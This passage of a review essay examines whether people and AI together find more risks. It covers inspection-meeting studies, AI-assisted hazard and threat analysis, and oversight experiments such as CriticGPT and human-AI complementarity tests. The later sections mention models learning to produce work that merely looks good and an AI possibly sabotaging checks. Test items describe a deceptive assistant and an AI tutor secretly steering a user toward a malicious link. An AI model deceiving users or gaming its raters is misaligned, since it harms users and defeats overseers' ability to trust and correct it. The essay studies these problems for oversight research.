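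A second study at AT&T, of more than 100 code inspections, seemed to contradict this. On average, reviewers first found 33% of the faults at the meeting. They found nothing new at many meetings, but as many as 80% of the faults at a few.

McCarthy and colleagues looked for the reason and found that high gains were associated with particular developers. Some developers searched for faults before the meeting and reported them there, while others only got to know the code beforehand and searched during the meeting. A fault found during the meeting counted as a meeting gain even if the developer would have found it alone. The researchers had field notes on when faults were found for 40% of the inspections, and in these only 30% of the gains came during or right after a visible discussion. If those inspections were typical, discussion led directly to about a tenth of all faults found. The researchers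 warn that this is imprecise, since something said early in a meeting can help a reviewer much later.

Teams also lose faults in meetings. Porter and colleagues, reporting on the first 17% of the planned code inspections, found that teams dropped 31% of the issues reviewers had written down before the meeting. Most of those may not have been true faults, because only 17% of the issues from preparation were. A later study, *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, gives clearer evidence. It compared the merged individual lists of 31 teams with the lists the same teams had after meeting. The merged lists contained significantly more real faults at every level of severity, so $L$ was larger than $G$ on average. Teams that put more effort into the meeting gained more, so some of the shortfall may be due to rushed meetings.

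The same study found that meetings were most likely to lose faults that only one inspector had found beforehand, and less likely to lose those that several had found. This pattern would be especially harmful to a human-AI team, because the items found by only one member are the ones that merging their lists adds.

### A second look instead of a meeting

A team that finds new faults in a meeting might have found as many if its members had searched again alone. McCarthy and colleagues tested this with 21 graduate students in teams of three. Some teams read a specification without taking notes and then searched for faults together. Others searched alone, wrote down what they found, and then met. In the remaining teams, members searched alone twice and never met. Each phase lasted up to two and a half hours.

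The teams that never met found an average of 46% of the known faults. Those whose members searched alone and then met found 23%, and those that searched only together found 19%. These averages exaggerate the difference because one of the two specifications was easier and the methods weren't spread evenly across them.

| Method | Water-level monitor (42 known faults) | Cruise control (26 known faults) |
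|---|---|---|
| Read, then search together | 38% (1 inspection) | 15% (4 inspections) |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1 inspection) | 23% (2 inspections) |
| Search alone twice | 47% (4 inspections) | 42% (1 inspection) |

Searching alone twice still did best on both documents, although four of the six figures are based on one or two inspections each. In one cruise-control team, the three members found 4, 1 and 3 faults in their first search. After the second search, the team had found 11 different faults, at least 3 of them new.

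According to a summary of Porter's research at the University of Maryland, inspections without meetings also found more faults when the experiment was repeated with 27 professional developers. They did better only because of the second phase, in which people working alone found more new faults than people in a meeting. Porter found no convincing evidence that meetings were better at finding particular faults. In a separate case study of about 3,000 industrial inspections, inspections without meetings did as well as inspections with meetings.

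These results support the earlier warning that people who list risks again after reading an AI's list will find more just because they looked twice. A fair comparison would give another group the same extra time without the AI.

The student experiment also bears on whether people should write down their findings before they hear from others. Teams whose members listed faults before meeting found more faults than teams that only searched together on one specification (23% against 15%) and fewer on the other (29% against 38%). There were too few teams to tell whether writing first affects the number of faults found. But it does make it possible to see which faults are lost in a meeting, and it gives people something to defend.

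Having people commit to their own judgments before discussion has been more useful for deciding which items to keep. Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl (2003), in *An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings*, had 37 students inspect a 47-page specification with 97 planted faults. Before any discussion, each student privately rated every reported fault from 1 (not a fault) to 5 (major). Software then picked out the reported faults whose ratings differed, and the teams discussed only those. Compared with paper-based meetings in an earlier experiment, these teams lost fewer true faults, and their meetings took considerably less effort. The comparison isn't exact because the earlier teams had also been asked to look for new faults.

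Porter still thinks meetings are useful for weeding out false alarms and making decisions together. An AI's list contains many false alarms, so meetings might be more useful for human-AI teams than for all-human ones. But a team can meet to judge the items already listed without expecting to find new ones in the meeting.

### Which group losses an AI avoids

The loss from waiting to speak is the easiest to avoid with an AI. The AI can finish its list before anyone starts, and a person typing notes beside it can write down an idea at any moment. But if the six members of a project team read the AI's log and then hold an ordinary meeting, they still have to wait for each other, so most of the problem remains.

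In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that a delay between having an idea and expressing it interferes with thinking of more. They simulated such delays for people working alone at computers. If they are right, people who read 40 AI-written risks before writing down their own might also think of fewer, even though nobody else is talking.

An AI may reduce the fear of judgment, since a person can suggest a hazard that might sound foolish without a colleague hearing it. But an engineer who expects the client or a manager to read the log still has an audience, and in the suburbs experiment an unseen audience cut the number of ideas almost in half.

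Free riding could get worse when a team includes an AI. Collaros and Anderson told each member of some brainstorming groups that all the others had done this before, and these groups produced the fewest ideas. The participants reported feeling inhibited, but Diehl and Stroebe suggest that they may also have thought their own efforts were dispensable among so many experts. People who regard the AI as an expert on everything could react the same way. As models improve, this belief becomes more reasonable and people will be more tempted to contribute nothing.

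*Anchoring*, which means starting from a given answer and adjusting it too little, can happen without turn-taking or an audience. It affected the people who saw a shortened fault tree, who were only looking at a piece of paper. An AI's list can anchor people just as well, and perhaps more strongly if it is long, well organised and confidently written. Anchoring is the cause of group loss that a scaffold seems most likely to introduce.

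### Who should list first

If the AI lists first, people get its suggestions from the start and save time, but they also see its examples before searching their own memories, which is when part-list cuing and the fault-tree effect occur. If people list first, they write down the hazards they would have thought of unaided before seeing the AI's list, which can still prompt them to think of more.

The usual objection to committing to an answer first is that people then defend it, as the doctors in the clinical data often did. This tendency should matter less while a team is adding risks to a list than when it starts deleting them.

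The evidence therefore favours this order, though none of these experiments tested the whole of it:

1. Each person lists risks alone, perhaps with general headings but without examples.
2. The AI makes its own list without seeing theirs, since it might otherwise follow their lead.
3. Somebody merges the lists and deletes only duplicates.
4. Each person studies the merged list alone and adds what is missing, with specific kinds of omission to look for.
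5. Everyone rates the items privately, and the team meets to discuss those on which the ratings differ.

In the hypothetical plant, the team would have all 26 hazards from the pooled list after the third step. Any real hazard that people add in the fourth step is an interaction gain, and interaction losses can occur only if someone deletes an item in the fifth. A team that starts from the AI's log has no such guarantee. Following the steps in this order also leaves a record of who thought of each hazard and when. The agency's experiment lacked that record for R13, the risk that appeared only on the hybrid team's list.

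This takes a second round of work, which is probably worthwhile for a chemical plant but may not be for a web page. Starting with the AI's list also makes more sense for beginners. They would think of fewer hazards on their own, so they have fewer to forget, and they may not know which headings to look under.

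## Experiments in which people start from AI-generated risks

To show that people and AI find more risks together, an experiment needs three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. It also needs a record of where each risk came from, because a team could copy 15 risks from an AI's list without finding any itself. The sprint-planning experiment had all three conditions, but only one team in each. Most of the other experiments lack at least one of these conditions.

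### Testing the AI without a team

Early studies tested whether a chatbot's answers were good enough to use. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, described a water heater to ChatGPT and asked it 78 questions about the heater's controls. The questions followed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method in which engineers take each command in a system and ask what would happen if the controller gave it too early, too late, for too long or not at all. One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90°C. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the inflow doesn't affect the temperature.

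Diemert and Weber found something correct and useful in 64% of ChatGPT's answers and something wrong in 59%. Wrong statements made up 11% of the words in answers about the simplest heater and 36% in answers about the most complex. Because the questions already named the possible hazards, the study shows little about whether ChatGPT could have identified them itself.

Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen (2024), in *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*, asked GPT-4 and 16 experts from Finnish construction companies to list and analyse the risks of renovating a 1930s health centre in Helsinki that would stay partly open during the work. Each reviewer scored two experts' answers and the AI's from 1 to 10, without knowing that an AI had taken part. For risk identification, GPT-4 scored 8.2 and the experts averaged 6.1, although the AI's plans lacked practicality and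 specific detail. These scores compare GPT-4 with the average expert, not with the experts' merged list. Nyqvist and colleagues recommend combining people and AI, but didn't test the combination.

Newer studies have tried to automate more of the analysis. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software in which a language model completes parts of an STPA, and tested it on engineers' analyses of real systems. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used advanced prompts to automate part of a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of a portable water production system. In a HAZOP, engineers search a design for deviations such as too much pressure. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) recommends better prompts, specialised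 training and stronger reasoning to make automated HAZOPs more reliable.

When researchers compare an AI's analysis with an existing human one, the AI gets no credit for real hazards that the engineers missed. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* describes a way to avoid this in threat modelling, the security counterpart of hazard analysis. The researchers took two applications that programmers had made vulnerable on purpose and counted how many of the known weaknesses an AI-assisted tool and a conventional Microsoft tool found. If other researchers gave the same applications to people with and without AI, they could measure recall for people alone, AI alone and the two together.

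### Teams with and without AI

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, came close to a full comparison. They applied STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand, and compared the results with analyses that human experts had already published. Experts gave ChatGPT brief instructions once in one arrangement and consulted it repeatedly in two others. Qi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable without experts' intervention, but that closer interaction might outperform experts alone. However, closer interaction also gives the experts a second look at the system, which could explain some of any improvement.

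*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* has the same difficulty. Medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers used AI to look for possible failures of a radiotherapy planning tool that earlier studies had missed. They all had at least three years' experience with the tool and might have found some new failures by looking again without AI.

Student projects allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can assign people to conditions at random. In *How generative AI supports novice project managers in creative reasoning*, Battistella (2026) asked teams of master's students in engineering management to compile a risk register, a table of a project's risks and planned responses, with or without AI. Independent experts judged the AI-assisted teams' registers more structured and comprehensive, especially in identifying and monitoring risks.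 Teams without AI showed more awareness of the project's context and of the people it affected. Battistella attributes the variation in results among AI-assisted teams to their skill at writing prompts.

This experiment had no register written by the AI alone, so it is unclear whether the students improved the AI's work a great deal or submitted it mostly unchanged. The latter would explain why their registers were comprehensive but less sensitive to context.

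Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, offer some evidence on how much of the AI's material teams keep. They ran ten workshops with 54 people on the effects of a chatbot companion or an AI system for allocating kidney transplants. Half of the teams could ask GPT-4.1 for hints, further risks, real incidents or help grouping their ideas.

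| Items listed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: risks | 80 | 96 |
| Chatbot: benefits and countermeasures | 83 | 146 |
| Kidney system: risks | 42 | 46 |
| Kidney system: benefits and countermeasures | 56 | 92 |

Govers and colleagues report that teams with AI produced 48% more items about the chatbot, but most of the extra items were benefits and countermeasures. The number of risks rose by 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. (They give the overall gain for the kidney system as 22%, but the counts in their table imply 41%.)

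Fewer than 25% of the ideas came directly from the AI. If that was also true of the chatbot risks, up to 23 of the teams' 96 came from the AI, which is more than the difference of 16 between the teams and the people without AI. The people in the teams may therefore have thought of fewer risks themselves than the people without AI did.

Teams mostly turned to the AI when they ran out of ideas or time, and several participants wanted to develop their own ideas first. This is close to the order the psychological research favours. An earlier version of the tool volunteered ideas every few minutes, and participants found it intrusive. But waiting until the end also has a drawback. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

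### A list from simulated stakeholders

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, gave teams a finished list of AI-generated risks before they began, instead of letting them ask for help. When asked for the risks of a chatbot, a language model tends to produce familiar ones such as privacy or bias. To get a wider range, the researchers had the model write from the viewpoints of many stakeholders, meaning people who affect the system or are affected by it.

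Their method starts with the roles of developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. The model plays each role in turn and names other stakeholders, then plays those stakeholders to name more. Software merges roles that are nearly the same, and the search stops when no new roles appear or after a set number of rounds. For the chatbot companion, this added roles such as parent, mental health researcher and clinical pharmacist.

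The software then draws an arrow from each role to the roles it named. It removes weak links and loops, leaving a *small-world network*, in which closely related roles form clusters joined by a few links. Each simulated stakeholder writes risks over several rounds. It sees only what was written in the previous round by the roles whose arrows point to it. This lets a group of related roles develop its own concerns before passing them on.

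Finally, the software ranks the risks by who raised them. In the version that produced the most novel risks, a role counts for more if it connects groups that otherwise have little contact. The measure is *betweenness centrality*, $C_{\text{bet}}$, which reflects how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. The score of a risk $R$ is the sum over all the stakeholders $s$ who raised it:

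$$\text{Score}(R) = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{contributors}(R)} C_{\text{bet}}(s)$$

A risk from a simulated parent can therefore rank above one from a product manager if the parent links family life to the people who build the system.

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops on the same chatbot. Five experts had rated these risks, and the researchers scored each AI method using the ratings of the risks that matched its output. On a five-point scale, novelty was 2.32 for a single prompt, 2.98 for simulated stakeholders without a network and 3.48 for the full method. The search for extra stakeholders seems to have mattered most. With only the original five roles, the same network and ranking scored 2.36, while a random network with the extra roles scored 3.22.

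These scores cannot show that the AI found anything the practitioners had missed, because only AI-written risks that matched a human one were rated. The simulated parent's risk, unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, got the top score for novelty, but the practitioners had also thought of it. The AI methods matched 108 of the 244 human risks (44%), so the practitioners would have added the other 136 to a merged list. The researchers don't report how many the AI would have added.

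### Forty chatbot users and two lists

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the AI's list helped people. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams of three or four. Six randomly chosen teams read a report with AI-generated risks, and the other five read one with risks the practitioners had identified. Each report printed in the paper lists 20 risks.

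Every team then filled in a Futures Wheel. Participants put the chatbot in the middle, wrote its immediate consequences in a ring around it, and asked "If this occurs, what happens next?" to fill two more rings.

| Average risks per team | Practitioners' list | AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams had the same number of immediate risks, but those with the AI's list added about three later consequences for each one, compared with two for the other teams. The extra consequences could help a company see how a small problem might grow. But the AI's list may have led to longer chains of consequences instead of more separate things that could go wrong. For example, a team adds three to the count if it writes that the chatbot makes users lonely, that loneliness leads to depression and that depression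 leads to missed work.

Zhou and colleagues don't report whether teams could copy risks from the reports onto the wheel. Copied risks would probably appear in the inner ring, where the averages are equal, so most of the difference is probably the teams' own work. A longer list that might include the AI's own items would be weaker evidence that the reports prompted teams to think of further risks.

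The types of risk that teams named also seem to reflect what they had read. Half of the 20 risks on the AI's list were technical problems, such as failing to notice that a user is in danger. Teams that read this list named an average of 3.5 failures or limitations of the AI system, while the other teams named none. The practitioners' list included hacking and data breaches, and teams that read it named slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 against 1.0).

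Wording could explain some of the difference in totals. The AI's list consists of full sentences, such as "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly." Several of the practitioners' entries are fragments, such as "Possibilities of scams" and "Difficulties in legislating effectively." It's easier to think of what could follow from a specific event than from a vague heading. Rewriting the practitioners' risks in the same style would have made the comparison fairer.

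The practitioners' list may not have come entirely from people either. Zhou and colleagues say it came from eight workshops in the research by Govers and colleagues, in which participants started without a list. But Govers and colleagues describe 11 chatbot workshops, at least five of which used an AI tool. At least two of the eight must therefore have used one, unless some of the eight were not among those 11.

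The 35% difference in totals is large, but it comes from only 11 teams, and Zhou and colleagues report neither a significance test nor how much the teams varied. Both groups also started with a list rather than a blank page, so the experiment compares two ways of preparing a workshop and doesn't test synergy. In memory experiments, a partial list can make people forget other items. If that happened here, both lists may have reduced the teams' output, and the AI's list may have reduced it less.

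### Novelty, severity and false alarms

The value of a longer list depends on whether the extra risks are serious and unfamiliar or false alarms. Zhou and colleagues counted and classified the risks from the 11 teams but didn't have anyone rate them. Consequences in the outer rings are also more speculative, because each depends on the one before it.

In Govers and colleagues' study, raters found the chatbot risks from AI-assisted teams more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30) than those from teams without AI, but not significantly more novel (1.83 against 1.80 out of 3). For the kidney system, none of these ratings differed significantly, but the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to that use (1.96 against 1.75 out of 3). Because only three chatbot teams had AI and three didn't, the differences could also come from who was on which team.

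A well-written false alarm can sound plausible. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, measured false alarms directly in a pilot with 41 master's students. The students read about two common software tasks and judged 20 security threats, ten real and ten bogus. Some could ask ChatGPT for advice, some had a diagram of how data moved through the system, some had both and some had neither.

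| Help available | Real threats accepted | Bogus threats accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% |
| AI | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| Diagram and AI | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% |

AI advice was associated with about two more correct finds, with or without a diagram. It was also associated with 1.6 more false alarms among students without a diagram and 3.9 more among those with one. All the students who consulted the AI accepted its first answer, and most knew little about security. They used a version of GPT-3.5, so the error rates are out of date, but people may still tend to accept the first answer.

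More specific prompts can lead AI to raise fewer false alarms but miss more risks. When Qi and colleagues tailored their prompts to STPA, ChatGPT's results became more relevant but less comprehensive.

Other items are correct but useless. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, give examples for a face-recognition system. One AI tool produced a warning that attackers might try many different face measurements, with the standard security advice to lock them out after repeated failures. Another listed keeping a log of login attempts as a threat, although that is a precaution. Verreydt and colleagues argue that a useful description identifies the flaw in the particular design, explains why it matters and proposes a remedy. In a count of risks, a generic warning adds as much as a specific one.

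### The missing comparisons

The table shows which conditions each study included and whether its results could reveal people's own additions.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | No | Yes | No | The AI's answers only |
| Nyqvist and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Separate human and AI answers |
| Qi and colleagues | Published analyses | Nearly, after brief instructions | Yes | Whole analyses |
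| *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* | Earlier studies | No | Yes | Failures that earlier studies missed |
| Battistella | Yes | No | Yes | Whole registers, including AI material |
| Govers and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | All items, with under 25% directly from the AI |
| Zhou and colleagues, team experiment | No, all had a list | No | Yes | Risks on the wheel, probably mostly the teams' own |
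| Mbaka and Tuma | Yes | No | Yes | Judgements of ready-made threats, no additions |

None of these studies counts interaction gains, which are real risks that a team finds but that neither people nor AI list when working alone. Govers and colleagues could get closest with the data they already have. They know roughly what share of ideas came from the AI, so they could publish the number of risks that people added in each workshop. They would still need a list from the AI working alone to see which of those risks it would also have found.

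### Whether AI makes different teams' lists alike

An AI's list could help every team find more risks and still reduce the total number an organisation identifies. Suppose two teams separately examine the hypothetical plant with 40 hazards. Without AI, each finds 20, including 10 that both find, so together they find 30. If both start from the same AI list, each might find 24, including 20 that both find, so together they would find 28, two fewer than without AI.

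If companies all use the same model, they could all overlook the same hazard. This matters little to a company with only one team, but more to a regulator or an industry that relies on different companies noticing different things.

The team experiments don't show whether teams given the same AI list become more alike in the risks they name. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the six teams with the AI's list produced about 126 risks, and the five with the practitioners' list produced 78. These totals count a risk once for each team that named it. If the AI-assisted teams mostly named the same risks, their combined list without duplicates could be shorter than that of the other five. The researchers could find out by comparing the teams' lists. They would also need teams that started without a list, since sharing the practitioners' list may make teams more alike too.

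Govers and colleagues argue that their AI-assisted teams kept their diversity of ideas. Their evidence is that these teams listed more items with the same average "uniqueness". But the raters judged whether an item was specific to the chatbot or the kidney system, not whether other teams had thought of it, so two teams with identical lists could both score highly.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment on marketing rather than risk. Students proposed ways to interest alumni in Bocconi University merchandise. The university reports that access to ChatGPT raised their scores by about 0.86 points on a five-point scale and made their proposals more like those of experts. That similarity may be good for a marketing plan, but if students were listing risks, it could mean that they find the hazards experts know about and overlook the same ones experts do.

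Some of the students also received training in critical thinking. According to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, students with both the training and ChatGPT had about as many ideas as those with ChatGPT alone, and their ideas were as varied as those of students with the training alone. Similar training might help a safety team get more ideas from an AI without narrowing the range of risks the team considers.

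Teams could also have each person start from a different list. In the radiotherapy study, each participant chose a model and wrote their own prompts. One gave the AI the tool's user manual and workflow guides. This freedom makes the results harder to reproduce, but the researchers wanted to find as many failures as possible, and different starting lists are more likely to lead people to different failures.

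## Experiments in checking AI output

AI safety researchers have compared how well people alone, AI alone and the two together find faults in an AI's work, a three-way comparison that most of those studies lack. Companies train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model give more answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters overlook a bug or a false statement, the training rewards it. Raters overlook more as models' answers get longer and more complicated, and a model can learn to produce work that only looks good.

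An AI can also check answers, often more accurately than the people companies hire to do it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for keeping people involved. First, AI checkers may have weaknesses that people don't share. Second, human values change, and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. Third, an AI might become able to sabotage the checking, so people need some way to supervise it. Experiments can test the first reason by measuring whether people catch faults that the AI misses. Jain and colleagues call the general aim *amplified oversight*, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including those that surpass human experts.

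### Reviewers who edited an AI's comments

In an early test at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Some contractors started with a blank form, while others started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, change, delete or add to. Other contractors graded the reviews without knowing who had written them.

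Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews, with fewer serious problems left out, than those who started from a blank form. But their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, so on this measure the teams showed augmentation without synergy. The test was also fairly favorable to people, because the code contained bugs that a contractor had already caught once.

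CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than unaided people did, and the human-AI teams fell in between. An AI can also avoid false alarms by reporting less, so McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write reviews of several lengths. Longer reviews contained more real bugs but also more invented ones. The teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone when their reviews were similarly comprehensive.

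The people therefore raised precision but barely changed the AI's recall. They more often kept or deleted its comments than reworded them or added their own, which helps explain this result. Only an added comment can be an interaction gain. The researchers didn't merge the unaided reviews with CriticGPT's, so the unaided contractors may have found bugs that the teams missed.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reread the answer alongside its comment, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without such comments, a second contractor substantially lowered the rating of a "flawless" answer only 6% of the time. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having CriticGPT pick out suspicious answers from the benefit of its explanations. Some contractors may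 also have believed a complaint simply because they had read it.

### Sending each item to whoever is likelier to be right

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried dividing the work instead. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users and asked whether each sentence was accurate. Their AI checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

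The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right about 80.6%. But the AI did much worse where its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people. Giving those 280 to the people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%:

$$87.7 + \frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5) \approx 89.3$$

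This is synergy, achieved without the people and the AI having to interact. It worked because the AI was less confident about sentences it was likely to get wrong, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on those sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is probably slightly too large, but the combination beat the AI alone at a range of cut-offs.

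They then tested whether the AI could help people with these difficult sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. Nine groups of raters each saw a different selection of the AI's output, and a tenth group saw none. Three of the ten groups show the pattern.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
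| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the rest of its row. These are averages for individual raters, which are lower than majority votes.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow the verdicts, right or wrong, and were only slightly more accurate than raters without help. Those who saw only search results and quotations had to reach their own conclusions. They did better when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. A bonus for accuracy, equal to the hourly rate, didn't stop raters from following wrong verdicts. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which didn't help but did no significant harm, perhaps because there was so much text that raters ignored it.

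Jain and colleagues report that dividing the work between the AI and raters who saw the evidence reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters. But the unaided figure came from an earlier round, and many of the later raters had practised since. In a third round, with practised raters in both groups, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence, so practice probably explains much of the earlier difference. For practised raters, seeing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

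### A smaller gain on more varied tasks

Jain then led a broader test, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required facts or expert knowledge, some required reading a long text, and some showed a conversation and asked whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. The researchers recruited 420 people and used GPT-5-mini as the AI. They left out one source on which the AI was almost perfect and used 40% of the remaining questions to tune the routing, which left 952 for the test.

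The people's majority vote was right on 49.9% of these questions and the AI on 68.9%. The best way of routing questions by confidence reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. The study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small, barely above the 5% chance of a positive result when there is no effect. Xu and colleagues found no clear evidence of synergy on the full test set.

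The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which items these were. In the conversations about deception, where people had the most to add, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. In one set, people noticed assistants that steered users towards finding a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links.

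The researchers also tried two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI got right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it got wrong, and the second increase could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, and people did adopt a suggestion in 61% of cases where the AI was wrong. Still, they corrected the AI's errors at least as often as people without help did.

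In the second, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, passed those it was unsure of to people, and assembled the final answer. This helped with some factual questions but failed on all 17 conversations about deception, although unaided people had judged 9 of them correctly. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned it into ten questions about gardening, including how to keep cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An AI-written risk log could fail in the same way if its headings cover the project's visible content but leave out the question that matters.

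### Opportunity, risk and the perfect chooser

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, describes the largest of these tests, in which 416 raters judged 3,957 items from eight datasets. Each item received three judgements in each of three conditions, 35,613 in total. For some items, raters decided whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an order, or which of two replies a user preferred. Other items tested facts, reasoning or cultural knowledge. The main AI was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also wrote the agency's risk log.

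The researchers considered more than 40 datasets and looked for ones on which a screening model scored below 70%, since a nearly perfect AI leaves people little to correct. This makes the suite useful for detecting synergy, but people would probably find fewer errors in an AI's ordinary work.

The majority answer of three unaided people was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The two were often right about different items.

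| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The 12.7% is the *opportunity* mentioned earlier, where only the people are right, and the 15.5% is the *risk*, where only the AI is right. (This kind of risk has nothing to do with the risks on a project team's list.) A perfect chooser picks the right answer whenever either side has it. Its accuracy is

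$$\Pr(\text{AI right}) + \text{opportunity} = 65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

Its gain over the better of the two sides is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which here is 12.7 points. If people's and Sonnet's errors had been independent, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%. Shared errors lowered it by 9 points.

The 78.0% is also partly luck. On test items about which of two replies a user preferred, people were right 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either of them gives it, would still score 70% on these items. It would score 75% if the two answers were independent coin flips, but a real chooser would have no way to tell which flip was right.

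Other corrections seem to reflect skill. Among short, explicit orders to the household robot, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. People were also more cautious in general, refusing 15 safe orders that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one safe order that people accepted. A team that refused an order whenever either side did would have judged 33 more of these orders correctly than Sonnet alone, but only one more than people alone.

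The suite also compares human-AI teams with a pair of AIs, a control that studies of such teams often lack. Always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash's answers would give 74.9% accuracy on the test items. Replacing either model with the three people would raise this to between 78.1% and 79.1%, even though the people were slightly less accurate than either model. This is some of the best evidence that people add something a second model doesn't, at least for models of this generation.

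### What assistance took away

Some raters had help from an AI. One group saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Another group worked through subtasks that Gemini had written and, in most cases, already answered. The researchers compared each group with the model that had helped it. In the table below, the last column for the assisted groups is calculated from their figures.

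| Raters | Model compared | Overall accuracy | Where the model was wrong | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| Saw Sonnet's three answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 72.4% |
| Unaided | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Worked through Gemini's subtasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 71.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed with Sonnet's answers and rose by two points with Gemini's subtasks, but both groups corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Gains of 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively, where the model was right offset this loss in the average. With Gemini's subtasks, the highest accuracy that any combination of the human and AI answers could achieve fell by about 5 points, even though average accuracy rose.

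Offering raters alternative answers didn't protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the items about replies. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so the reasons it gave may have persuaded them.

In one example, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The assistant gave an answer that made sense only if the user was male, but then denied knowing the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's answers did not, although Sonnet pointed out the contradiction in one of those answers.

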